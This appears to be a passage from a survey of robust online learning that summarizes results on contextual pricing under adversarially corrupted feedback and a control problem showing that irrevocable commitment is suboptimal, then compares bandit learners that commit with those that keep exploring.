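The other pricing paper, Castiglioni and Stradi's *Decoupling Corruption and Horizon in Robust Contextual Pricing* (2026), deals with valuations that vary with known features of the product or the buyer, so the result of testing one price is of little use in the next case. Castiglioni and Stradi first assume that C is known and that the seller learns whether each posted price was close to the valuation. The seller divides its observations into 2C + 1 separate sets and commits to a price only when it can predict the current valuation from each set alone. Each false observation can spoil only one set, so at least C + 1 predictions are sound. The seller then uses the median of the 2C + 1 predicted lower limits, which can be neither above the true valuation nor far below it. If the seller learns only whether each sale happened, the method needs more sets,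 because observations from prices far from the valuation also get into them.

When the seller doesn't know C, it keeps one set of observations and discards the set whenever a sale or a missing sale contradicts its prediction. It also has to decide how often to test after a contradiction. Returning to the initial frequency each time would add regret of order C log T. Ignoring contradictions when setting the frequency is worse, because the adversary can plant a new false observation whenever the seller rebuilds its set. Castiglioni and Stradi show that a budget of order log T · log(T/δ) could then cause regret proportional to T. Their algorithm tests slightly more often after each contradiction and when the features or the prediction are unfamiliar. With d features, its regret is of order Cd + d² log T + d log T · log(T/δ).

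They also prove that a seller who doesn't know C must incur extra regret from continued testing. No algorithm can guarantee, for every C and with probability at least 1 − 1/T, that regret stays within order C plus a term that grows more slowly than log² T. The proof compares an honest market in which the valuation is 1/2 with a corrupted one in which it is 1. A seller with low regret in the honest market rarely tests prices above 1/2, so some long stretch must contain very few such tests. In the corrupted market, the adversary makes the feedback match the honest market's until that stretch, then falsifies it in a random selection of rounds within the stretch. With some probability these rounds include every test, and the seller keeps charging half of what buyers would pay.

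### When a reviewed commitment is no longer a commitment

*Consistent Model Chasing Is Minimax Optimal* (Ho, 2026) shows that irrevocable commitment is strictly suboptimal in one adversarial control problem. A controller tries to keep a number near zero. In each step the number is multiplied by an unknown constant between −D and D, the controller adds an input, and an adversary adds a disturbance of at most 1. The best controller can guarantee that the number never exceeds 1 + D in size. If D is at least 1, any controller that settles on a fixed rule after a finite time has a worst case of at least 1 + 2D. Its worst case is infinite if its test inputs never exceed 1 while the number is at zero, since the adversary can cancel them exactly and the controller learns nothing. The result doesn't transfer directly to bandits. Ho judges a controller by the largest size the number reaches, and a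 wrong rule can make errors grow without limit, whereas a bandit learner on the wrong arm loses the same Δ in each round. Ho's adversary also acts in every step and has no total budget.

Ho remarks that a scheme which keeps updating after its commitment "is not committed". By this standard, a bandit learner still explores and then commits if there is a round after which no reward can change its arm, although its exploration may come in several parts. A learner with one scheduled audit and a seller who commits after C + 1 passed tests both qualify, because all their backtracking happens before the final commitment. An adversary that has controlled the result up to that point can then stop poisoning the feedback.

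BARBAR and the pricing algorithms for an unknown budget have no such round, so they belong with the learners that keep exploring. A learner that only monitors its chosen arm is harder to classify, because it pulls the same arms as explore-then-commit unless the reward drops, but it can revise its commitment until the end of the horizon.

The difference between a single audit and continuous checking matters most when results arrive late, as in a clinical trial. A single audit adds one more wait for results, because the learner can make all the audit pulls at the same time. Continuous checking requires results to keep arriving while the learner is still choosing arms.
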